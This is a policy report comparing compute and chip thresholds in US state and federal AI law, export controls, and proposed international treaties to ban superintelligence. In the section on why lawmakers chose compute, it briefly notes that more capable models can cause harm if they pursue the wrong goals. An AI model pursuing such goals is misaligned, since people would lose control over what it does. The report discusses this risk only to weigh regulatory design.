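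Under SB 53, the department should take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards in these reviews. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. The current threshold is fairly simple and gives developers fairly good advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because most of the necessary records belong to the developer.

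In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged Newsom's point about small models, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. So the law Newsom signed has the same gap he criticised in SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally looked more like SB 1047. Its threshold combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It would also have covered some models made by distillation. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, these were smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs to have similar capabilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

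Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's $500 million revenue test and its definition of a frontier model, including the stages of training that count. It drops the rule on distillation, so a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a very large one without passing the threshold in any of the three states, as long as the small model's own training stays below 10^26 operations. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according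 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later violations at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York is stricter than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the cost of supervision. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the act does not require a company to pass a safety test before filing. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. In November 2026, the codified text on Public.Law's *N.Y. General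 Business Law Section 1424* still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

Illinois was the third state to act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and that it was the first of the three to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law, and has a 72-hour reporting deadline and a disclosure statement like New York's.

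From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's transparency rules and followed their own frameworks. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. These requirements include much of what California removed from SB 53. However, the Illinois law sets no minimum standard for how safe a developer's framework must make a model.

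Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because the leading developers operate in all three states. The federal government could still override them. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace "cumbersome" state laws with a light national framework.

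### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Number of operations | Second criterion | What is counted | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None in the interim thresholds | Operations used in training, with no list of stages | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
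| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Computing cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Training and fine-tuning, each with its own threshold | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, and no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency and incident reports, and a published safety framework for large developers | In force |
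| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus yearly audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The second criterion, training cost in SB 1047 and developer revenue in SB 53, can matter as much as the number of operations. Suppose a startup with $200 million in revenue rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each, trains a general-purpose model with just over 10^26 operations, and releases it. The computing costs about $140 million. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit. Under SB 53, the startup has to publish the basic transparency report and report any critical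 safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and isn't subject to the $1 million penalty.

If a company with $600 million in revenue trained an identical model, SB 53 would require the framework and the risk summaries as well. The revenue test spares companies that may find compliance expensive, which was one of the legislature's stated aims. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a well-funded startup can afford a very large training run long before its revenue reaches $500 million.

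## Has any law already regulated who holds AI chips?

US governments have written rules for AI hardware as well as for training runs, but none of the rules described here limits how many chips a company may own inside the United States. Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large clusters to report them, and California's SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to check their customers. Export controls do limit quantities, but only for chips going abroad.

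### Reporting large clusters

Alongside its rules on models, the 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The holder had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The order's text in the Federal Register set three interim criteria, and a cluster had to meet all of them:

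- The machines were physically together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links ran between them. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, and this criterion left out machines with slow connections.
- The cluster had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Because this is a peak speed, a cluster counted even if it stood idle.

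At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, meeting the capacity criterion would take roughly 100,000 H100s, which would cost $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. That number of chips is more than 12,000 times the eight that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow an individual. However, the order did not specify a numerical precision, and at 8 bits 50,000 H100s would be enough. With NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, it would take about 25,000 at 16 bits and about 5,600 at 8 bits.

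A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A company could also reach that total in 90 days with 32,000 H100s, and would then have had to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster rule also applied to owners who trained no models.

The order also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Secretary defined such models more precisely, the test required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the three criteria above. By the 16-bit measure, a foreign customer could have rented 50,000 H100s in one data centre and passed 10^26 operations in about two months without meeting the test.

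### The proposed rule of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies and individuals would have told BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, given them 30 days to answer, and kept the answers confidential.

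BIS both broadened and narrowed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by putting 60,000 H100s in each of two linked buildings. But it raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections. It also specified that the 10^20 figure excluded the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros, but it still did not specify the length of the numbers used in the calculations.

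The proposal was more detailed about models than about hardware. BIS's questions had to cover everything the order asked about models, along with other information about safety or national security. The required topics did not include the location or capacity of clusters, which the order had specifically asked for, although BIS could have asked about them.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that answering its questions would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. This was a small burden for companies that could afford 100,000 chips. BIS never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order on which the proposal was based.

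### SB 1047's checks on customers

California's SB 1047 used almost the same definition of a cluster as the federal order, without the requirement that the machines be in one place. It applied to whoever operated the cluster, and its duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
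- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties resemble the identity checks that banks carry out on new customers. They would have helped the state find the many developers who rent their chips. But they would not have applied to a company that used its own cluster only for its own work, because it would have had no customers to check. The bill would not have required operators to get the state's permission, or limited the size of a cluster or the number of chips one customer could rent. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 did not restore these provisions.

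### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and limited who could receive them and how many. The rule also applied to chips made abroad with American technology. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said the aim was to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

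The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in any of those places without a numerical limit. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries faced a cap, about 150 of them according to Brookings' *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership*.

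The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, which avoids some of the ambiguity in the 2023 order's cluster threshold. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule as it appeared in the Federal Register, has these limits for the middle group:

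| Recipient | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One country, for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country with a security agreement with the US | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

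Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also puts the country cap at roughly 50,000 H100s. The cap covered the chips a country could accumulate over three years, excluding those exported before 2025. Once a country reached it, BIS would refuse further licences.

A buyer could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license if it certified that it was within the limit. The rule counted all purchases under the same ultimate parent company together, so a buyer could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping around 200 H100s.

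Larger buyers could apply to become a "national validated end user". According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an approved company's chips did not count against the country's cap. By 2027, one such company could have held more than six times as many chips as the country's ordinary allocation. In return, it had to meet security conditions, such as vetting staff and having guards or an intrusion alarm at each data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American AI standards. The country cap therefore served more to push large buyers into a supervised system than to limit computing.

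Twice a year, approved companies also had to report to BIS the chips they had at each facility, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. Of the measures described here, this came closest to a register of who holds AI chips. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country.

The Framework even limited some American companies. Cloud companies based in the US or a partner country could apply for "universal" approval, which let them build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each. Approved companies could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the US and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with 400,000 H100s could have put at most 100,000 outside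 the group, with at most 28,000 in any one country there. These limits were shares of the company's total, which it could increase without limit by buying more chips for use at home.

### The 10^26 threshold in the same rule

The Framework also used a training-compute threshold. It required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and the model took 10^26 or more operations to train. BIS would normally refuse licences for recipients outside the partner countries. This threshold could rise without a new decision by officials, unlike the others in American and European law. The rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model, so better published models would have raised the threshold.

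Approved companies needed BIS's authorisation to train such a model outside the partner countries, or to rent out chips to train one for a customer based outside those countries. Without authorisation, they could fine-tune one using no more than 25% of the original training operations, and rent out chips for inference.

The chip cap and the restrictions on training and weights covered different risks. A middle-group country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s, in one cluster running at 40% of peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap alone would not have prevented such a country from training a frontier model, but the other restrictions gave BIS a further check. The combination was unusually strict for an American AI rule, though it applied by geography and companies could still train models of any size in the United States.

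### How the Framework ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Brookings had objected that the rule would create an artificial scarcity of chips and leave a few American companies to ration them.

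The announcement did not repeal the rule. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026), a decision by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the rule was still legally in effect even though the Commerce Department was acting as if it were not. BIS planned to rescind it formally by the end of the fiscal year in September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. In practice, companies never had to comply with the caps.

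The administration considered a replacement that would also have covered the whole world. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the buyer wanted. The Commerce Department promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's, but Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that people familiar with the draft found it quite burdensome too. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

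### Export controls and location checks in 2026

A different kind of quantity limit took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had normally refused licences to export advanced chips to China. Under its new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it considers applications case by case for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal. The exporter must show that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen the people who use them remotely.

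IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief, estimates that the 50% limit would allow exports of about 890,000 chips to China. That is nearly 18 times what the Framework would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country over three years, although BIS can still refuse any application. Unlike a holdings cap, the limit rises when Americans buy more of the same chip, and it does not restrict how many chips a single Chinese company can accumulate.

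Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced chips abroad have some mechanism for detecting diversion to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. One way to use such signals is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

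The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, although they put nothing in writing. If his account is right, the bill's main obstacle is not technical.

The bill would still leave the government a lot of discretion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. Rehman objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a holder could move chips before the inspectors arrive. In November, the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress might include in the annual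 defence bill. The Chip Security Act covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would not apply to a chip that stays in the United States.

### What an American company may own at home

| Rule | What it does | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reporting | Requires reports | Holders of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
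| BIS's proposed rule of 2024 | Requires quarterly reports | US companies and individuals above the thresholds | Never final |
| SB 1047, cluster duties | Requires customer checks and a means of shutdown | Operators of large clusters | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Requires licences and caps quantities | Exporters, foreign buyers and approved cloud companies | Not enforced since May 2025 |
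| Export rule for H200-class chips | Requires licences and caps shipments | Exporters to China and Macau | In effect since January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Would require location checks | Companies that export or hold chips abroad | Bill in Congress |

An American company that owned 200,000 H100s in one building in Texas and used them only for its own work would have had to report the cluster under the 2023 order. None of the other rules in the table that took effect would have required anything of it, and in December 2026 it could double its holdings without telling BIS. If it trained a large enough model there, it might have duties under the state laws or the EU AI Act, but because of the model rather than its chip holdings.

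A cap on such a company's holdings would probably need new legislation. BIS based the cluster reports on a power in the Defense Production Act to obtain information, which does not by itself allow it to limit ownership. Export controls allow BIS to refuse a transaction, but a sale between two American companies for use in Texas is not an export.

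## What do advocates of a superintelligence ban want to cap, and at what level?

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence want to prohibit even training runs far smaller than today's largest. They also want to monitor all but small groups of AI chips, so that nobody can secretly carry out a prohibited run. Their best-known number is eight chips, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's more detailed draft international agreement sets the threshold at 16 chips and adds three limits on training.

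### The book's eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, applies their eight-chip limit to "unmonitored" H100s, so a person could own nine as long as the authorities could check what the chips were doing. Some readers mistakenly think the limit would make owning nine illegal even with monitoring.

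Readers may also picture ordinary graphics cards, which would make the rule seem to affect far more people. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, according to the website. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, published in 2026, puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so eight H100s would match 24 to 80 such PCs.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not calculate their limit of eight chips. They argue that governments should not try to find the largest safe data centre, because setting the limit too high would kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects. This is a good reason for a low limit if a slightly higher one really could lead to extinction, but it is as good a reason for four chips as for eight. Eight does leave a wide margin, since eight H100s perform in a year about one five-thousandth of the operations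 used to train Grok 4.

The If Anyone Builds It website also has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, this is twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the book and is probably still safe for some time. The draft describes its numbers as the drafters' best guesses.

### The training limits in MIRI's draft agreement

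MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. A technical body would run the system, and both governments could veto its decisions. The agreement would treat training runs differently depending on their size:

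- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without telling the coalition.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval in advance and would have to accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.
- For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, any further training above 10^23 would be illegal.

MIRI calls 10^22 the "Monitored Threshold", but the rule for training runs above it is closer to a licence. The developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. The treaty on the book's website is more lenient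 about approval, because a developer could normally go ahead if the international agency had not responded within 30 days.

These limits are much lower than the thresholds in existing law. MIRI's threshold for prohibiting training is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training would need approval starting at 10^22 operations, a tenth of the level the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A run of that size costs about $14,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed.

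The limit on existing models would also affect companies that adapt them. The company in the earlier example, which trains Llama 3.1 further on 1,000 rented H100s, has no new duties in the EU. Under MIRI's draft, its 10^24 operations would be ten times the legal limit.

The draft counts pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters. It doesn't mention generating synthetic data, which the Commission often counts. For calculations with numbers longer than 16 bits, the draft converts the total into the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. With shorter numbers, every operation counts in full, so a developer could not stay under the limit by switching to 8-bit training.

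The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 operations. Anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the EU's rules, MIRI's draft has no procedure for a developer that has already exceeded the limit to argue that its model is an exception.

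### What would happen to the chips

The draft's hardware rules apply to any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit. Three in one building would exceed it, even if they weren't connected, and so would a single 72-chip rack of NVIDIA's GB200 system.

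The drafters define an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. The limit on unmonitored chips would be three or four NVIDIA Rubins by 16-bit speed but only one by 8-bit speed.

Governments would have 120 days to find all groups of chips above the limit, bring them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice to the technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction.

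The draft sets no maximum on how many chips a company may own. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, and continue to run existing models under inspection. Smaller owners might have to move their chips to a larger data centre. A university laboratory with 24 H100s, for example, would still own them but might have to use them over the internet.

Companies, including large cloud providers, could keep using the chips in a facility only if inspectors could tell permitted work there from prohibited training. Otherwise, the companies would have to switch those chips off. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, because current chips have only limited security features.

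### How the chip limit enforces the training limit

MIRI's draft uses chip limits to make its training limits enforceable. Companies would have enough chips for a prohibited run only in declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor their use. People operating outside those facilities would not be monitored, but they would have too few chips to finish such a run in a reasonable time.

At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, or 2 × 10^23 per year, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips run at 50% of peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which double that peak. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. NVIDIA measured a smaller gain from 8-bit training on newer chips, which would cut the five years only to a little under four.

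| Training total | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s at 40% of 16-bit peak | 16 H100s on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 | No further training of existing models above this | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training above this | 5 years | 2 years |

All of these times would double under the book's limit of eight chips.

Even two years is much longer than developers normally spend on a training run, so the chip limit would seriously hinder training a new model with more than 10^24 operations. The chip limit would do little to enforce the approval rule, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because people could reach 10^22 on undeclared chips. It also seems fairly weak at enforcing the limit on existing models, because someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could, within a few months, add more than 10^23 operations of training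 to a model that may already be very capable.

It would still be illegal for owners of small groups of chips to do this. The draft also forbids them to link their groups together or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But the authorities would have to learn of violations by other means, such as whistleblowers.

### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use small runs to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but it is hard to infer the model's real abilities from these forecasts, which also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation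 to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

The limit of 10^24 operations is slightly below the training compute of some models near the state of the art in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. MIRI wanted a margin for better algorithms. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and it imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. By then, a run of 10^24 operations would match a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations using algorithms from late 2025.

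MIRI gives more practical reasons for the other two training limits. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those copies, but Scher and colleagues think a limit of 10^23 would let governments stop large modifications. They set the approval threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs above that threshold, the technical body would also learn whether algorithms were still improving despite the agreement's restrictions on research.

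The 16-chip limit is a compromise, since a lower limit would slow prohibited training further but be harder to enforce. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which few individuals could afford, although a well-funded university laboratory might have about that many. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI admits that authorities probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16, but also says the limit may have to fall to eight.

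All of the training limits depend on the agreement's restrictions on AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make smaller runs dangerous. The treaty on the book's website would restrict any research that improved the methods for creating frontier models. In its 2026 summary, MIRI describes a narrower rule, covering training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. The limits on chips and training are the same in both versions.

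### Are the limits too low?

Critics object that a limit of 16 chips is absurdly low. Running at 50% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. Models trained with that much compute have not caused a catastrophe, so governments could apparently allow much larger groups of chips without much danger. If they wanted it to take 50 years to train a comparable model, and algorithms became ten times as efficient, they could allow about 64 unmonitored H100s.

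MIRI replies that this calculation uses the wrong total, because its chip limit is meant to keep training runs below 10^24 operations, not 5 × 10^26. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 in six months. This is a sound defence of the chip limit only for someone who already accepts the training limit.

The training limit is harder to defend. MIRI wrote that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and that it wanted to prevent superintelligence, not freeze AI at its current level. It still chose a limit far below those models because it didn't know how much further developers could safely go. Progress in algorithms explains only part of the gap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take almost six years before a training run of 10^24 operations could match one of 5 × 10^26, although MIRI believes recent progress has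 been much faster.

The rest of the case depends on how likely one thinks a somewhat larger run is to lead to disaster. If there is even a small chance of human extinction, it may be reasonable to give up several years of better models. Someone who thinks there is practically no such chance at 10^25 operations will find the limit far too strict. People would also give up less than the number suggests, because they could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 operations.

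International agreements have set limits below existing levels before. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They add that such precedents show a measure is politically feasible, not that it would work for AI.

The limits could also be too high. MIRI describes 10^24 as a bet that nobody could train a superintelligence with that many operations using the algorithms available when the agreement begins. It also assumes that 10^22 would not be enough, even with methods from illegal research. If either assumption looked wrong, the head of the technical body could change the training or chip limits immediately for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to approve keeping the change after that.

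### Two other designs

The limit of 10^24 operations appeared two years earlier in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, calls it the "Moratorium Threshold". Countries would have to ban developing, possessing or using models above it. This is stricter than MIRI's draft, because people would have to stop using existing models such as Llama 3.1. Countries would also have to regulate models above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 operations, which a single H100 would reach in about a month at 40% of peak speed.

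The treaty has no numerical limit on chips. Governments would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and would have to allow comprehensive verification. They would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year.

This treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train large models with shorter numbers. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the operations they use. If governments instead converted operations in proportion to the length of the numbers, a developer could use 2 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, or 4 × 10^24 at 8 bits, before reaching the threshold. MIRI's counting rule avoids this problem.

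Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, proposes much higher limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he would cap the total computation behind any model's output, most of it from training, at 10^27 operations, and how fast an AI system runs at 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second.

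Aguirre's speed cap matches the 2023 US order's reporting threshold for clusters, about the speed of 100,000 H100s, but it limits how fast an AI system runs, not how many chips a company owns. A company could own a million H100s if none of its systems ran faster than the cap. Using 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, it would take more than nine months to reach the cap on total computing.

Aguirre equates his reporting threshold of 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit numbers, but the B200 figure holds only if those chips use 4-bit numbers, since at 16 bits a B200 is less than three times as fast as an H100. He also estimates that such a cluster would take several months to reach 10^25 operations. The time works out to about four months at full speed and nearly ten at 40% of that speed.

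| Proposal | Limit on chips | Limit on training | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Monitoring above about 8 H100s | No figure attached to the eight-chip limit | Not covered by the eight-chip limit |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitoring in declared facilities above 16 H100-equivalents | Approval above 10^22, prohibition above 10^24 | Use allowed, further training up to 10^23 |
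| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Reports on large concentrations, with no figure | Regulation above 10^21, prohibition above 10^24 | Prohibited above 10^24 |
| Aguirre's proposal | None on ownership, but a cap of 10^20 operations per second on running AI systems | Reports above 10^25, prohibition above 10^27 | Same caps as new models |

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times as high as MIRI's, and even Grok 4 used only half the operations it allows. He intends the caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and would rely on licensing and strict legal liability to control less powerful systems. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and thinks better algorithms may require lower caps.

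Governments could also track chips without banning large training runs. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends "Plan A", which would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Plan A would let AI become more capable over about a decade, under a gradually rising ceiling agreed by the United States and China.

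## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to capability among models built with similar methods at about the same time, but a poor one across several years or between models with different kinds of post-training. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

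### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler use a chain of correlations to justify identifying potentially dangerous models by their training compute. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals.

When researchers train a series of increasingly large models with the same methods, loss falls smoothly as compute rises. This pattern, called a "scaling law", lets researchers forecast the loss of a large run from several small ones. The link between compute and capability is looser, but researchers can measure it too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It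 estimates that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, other things being equal.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares small companies. The obvious way to stay below a threshold is to train with less compute, which normally produces a weaker model. Caputo (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see which companies are scaling up.

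Tests of a model's abilities measure what lawmakers care about more directly than training compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. They also expected the measure to weaken gradually as algorithms improved. The pace of that weakening matters a great deal for a law with a fixed compute threshold.

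### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

To get this figure, they first needed a measure of capability that works over several years, because models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

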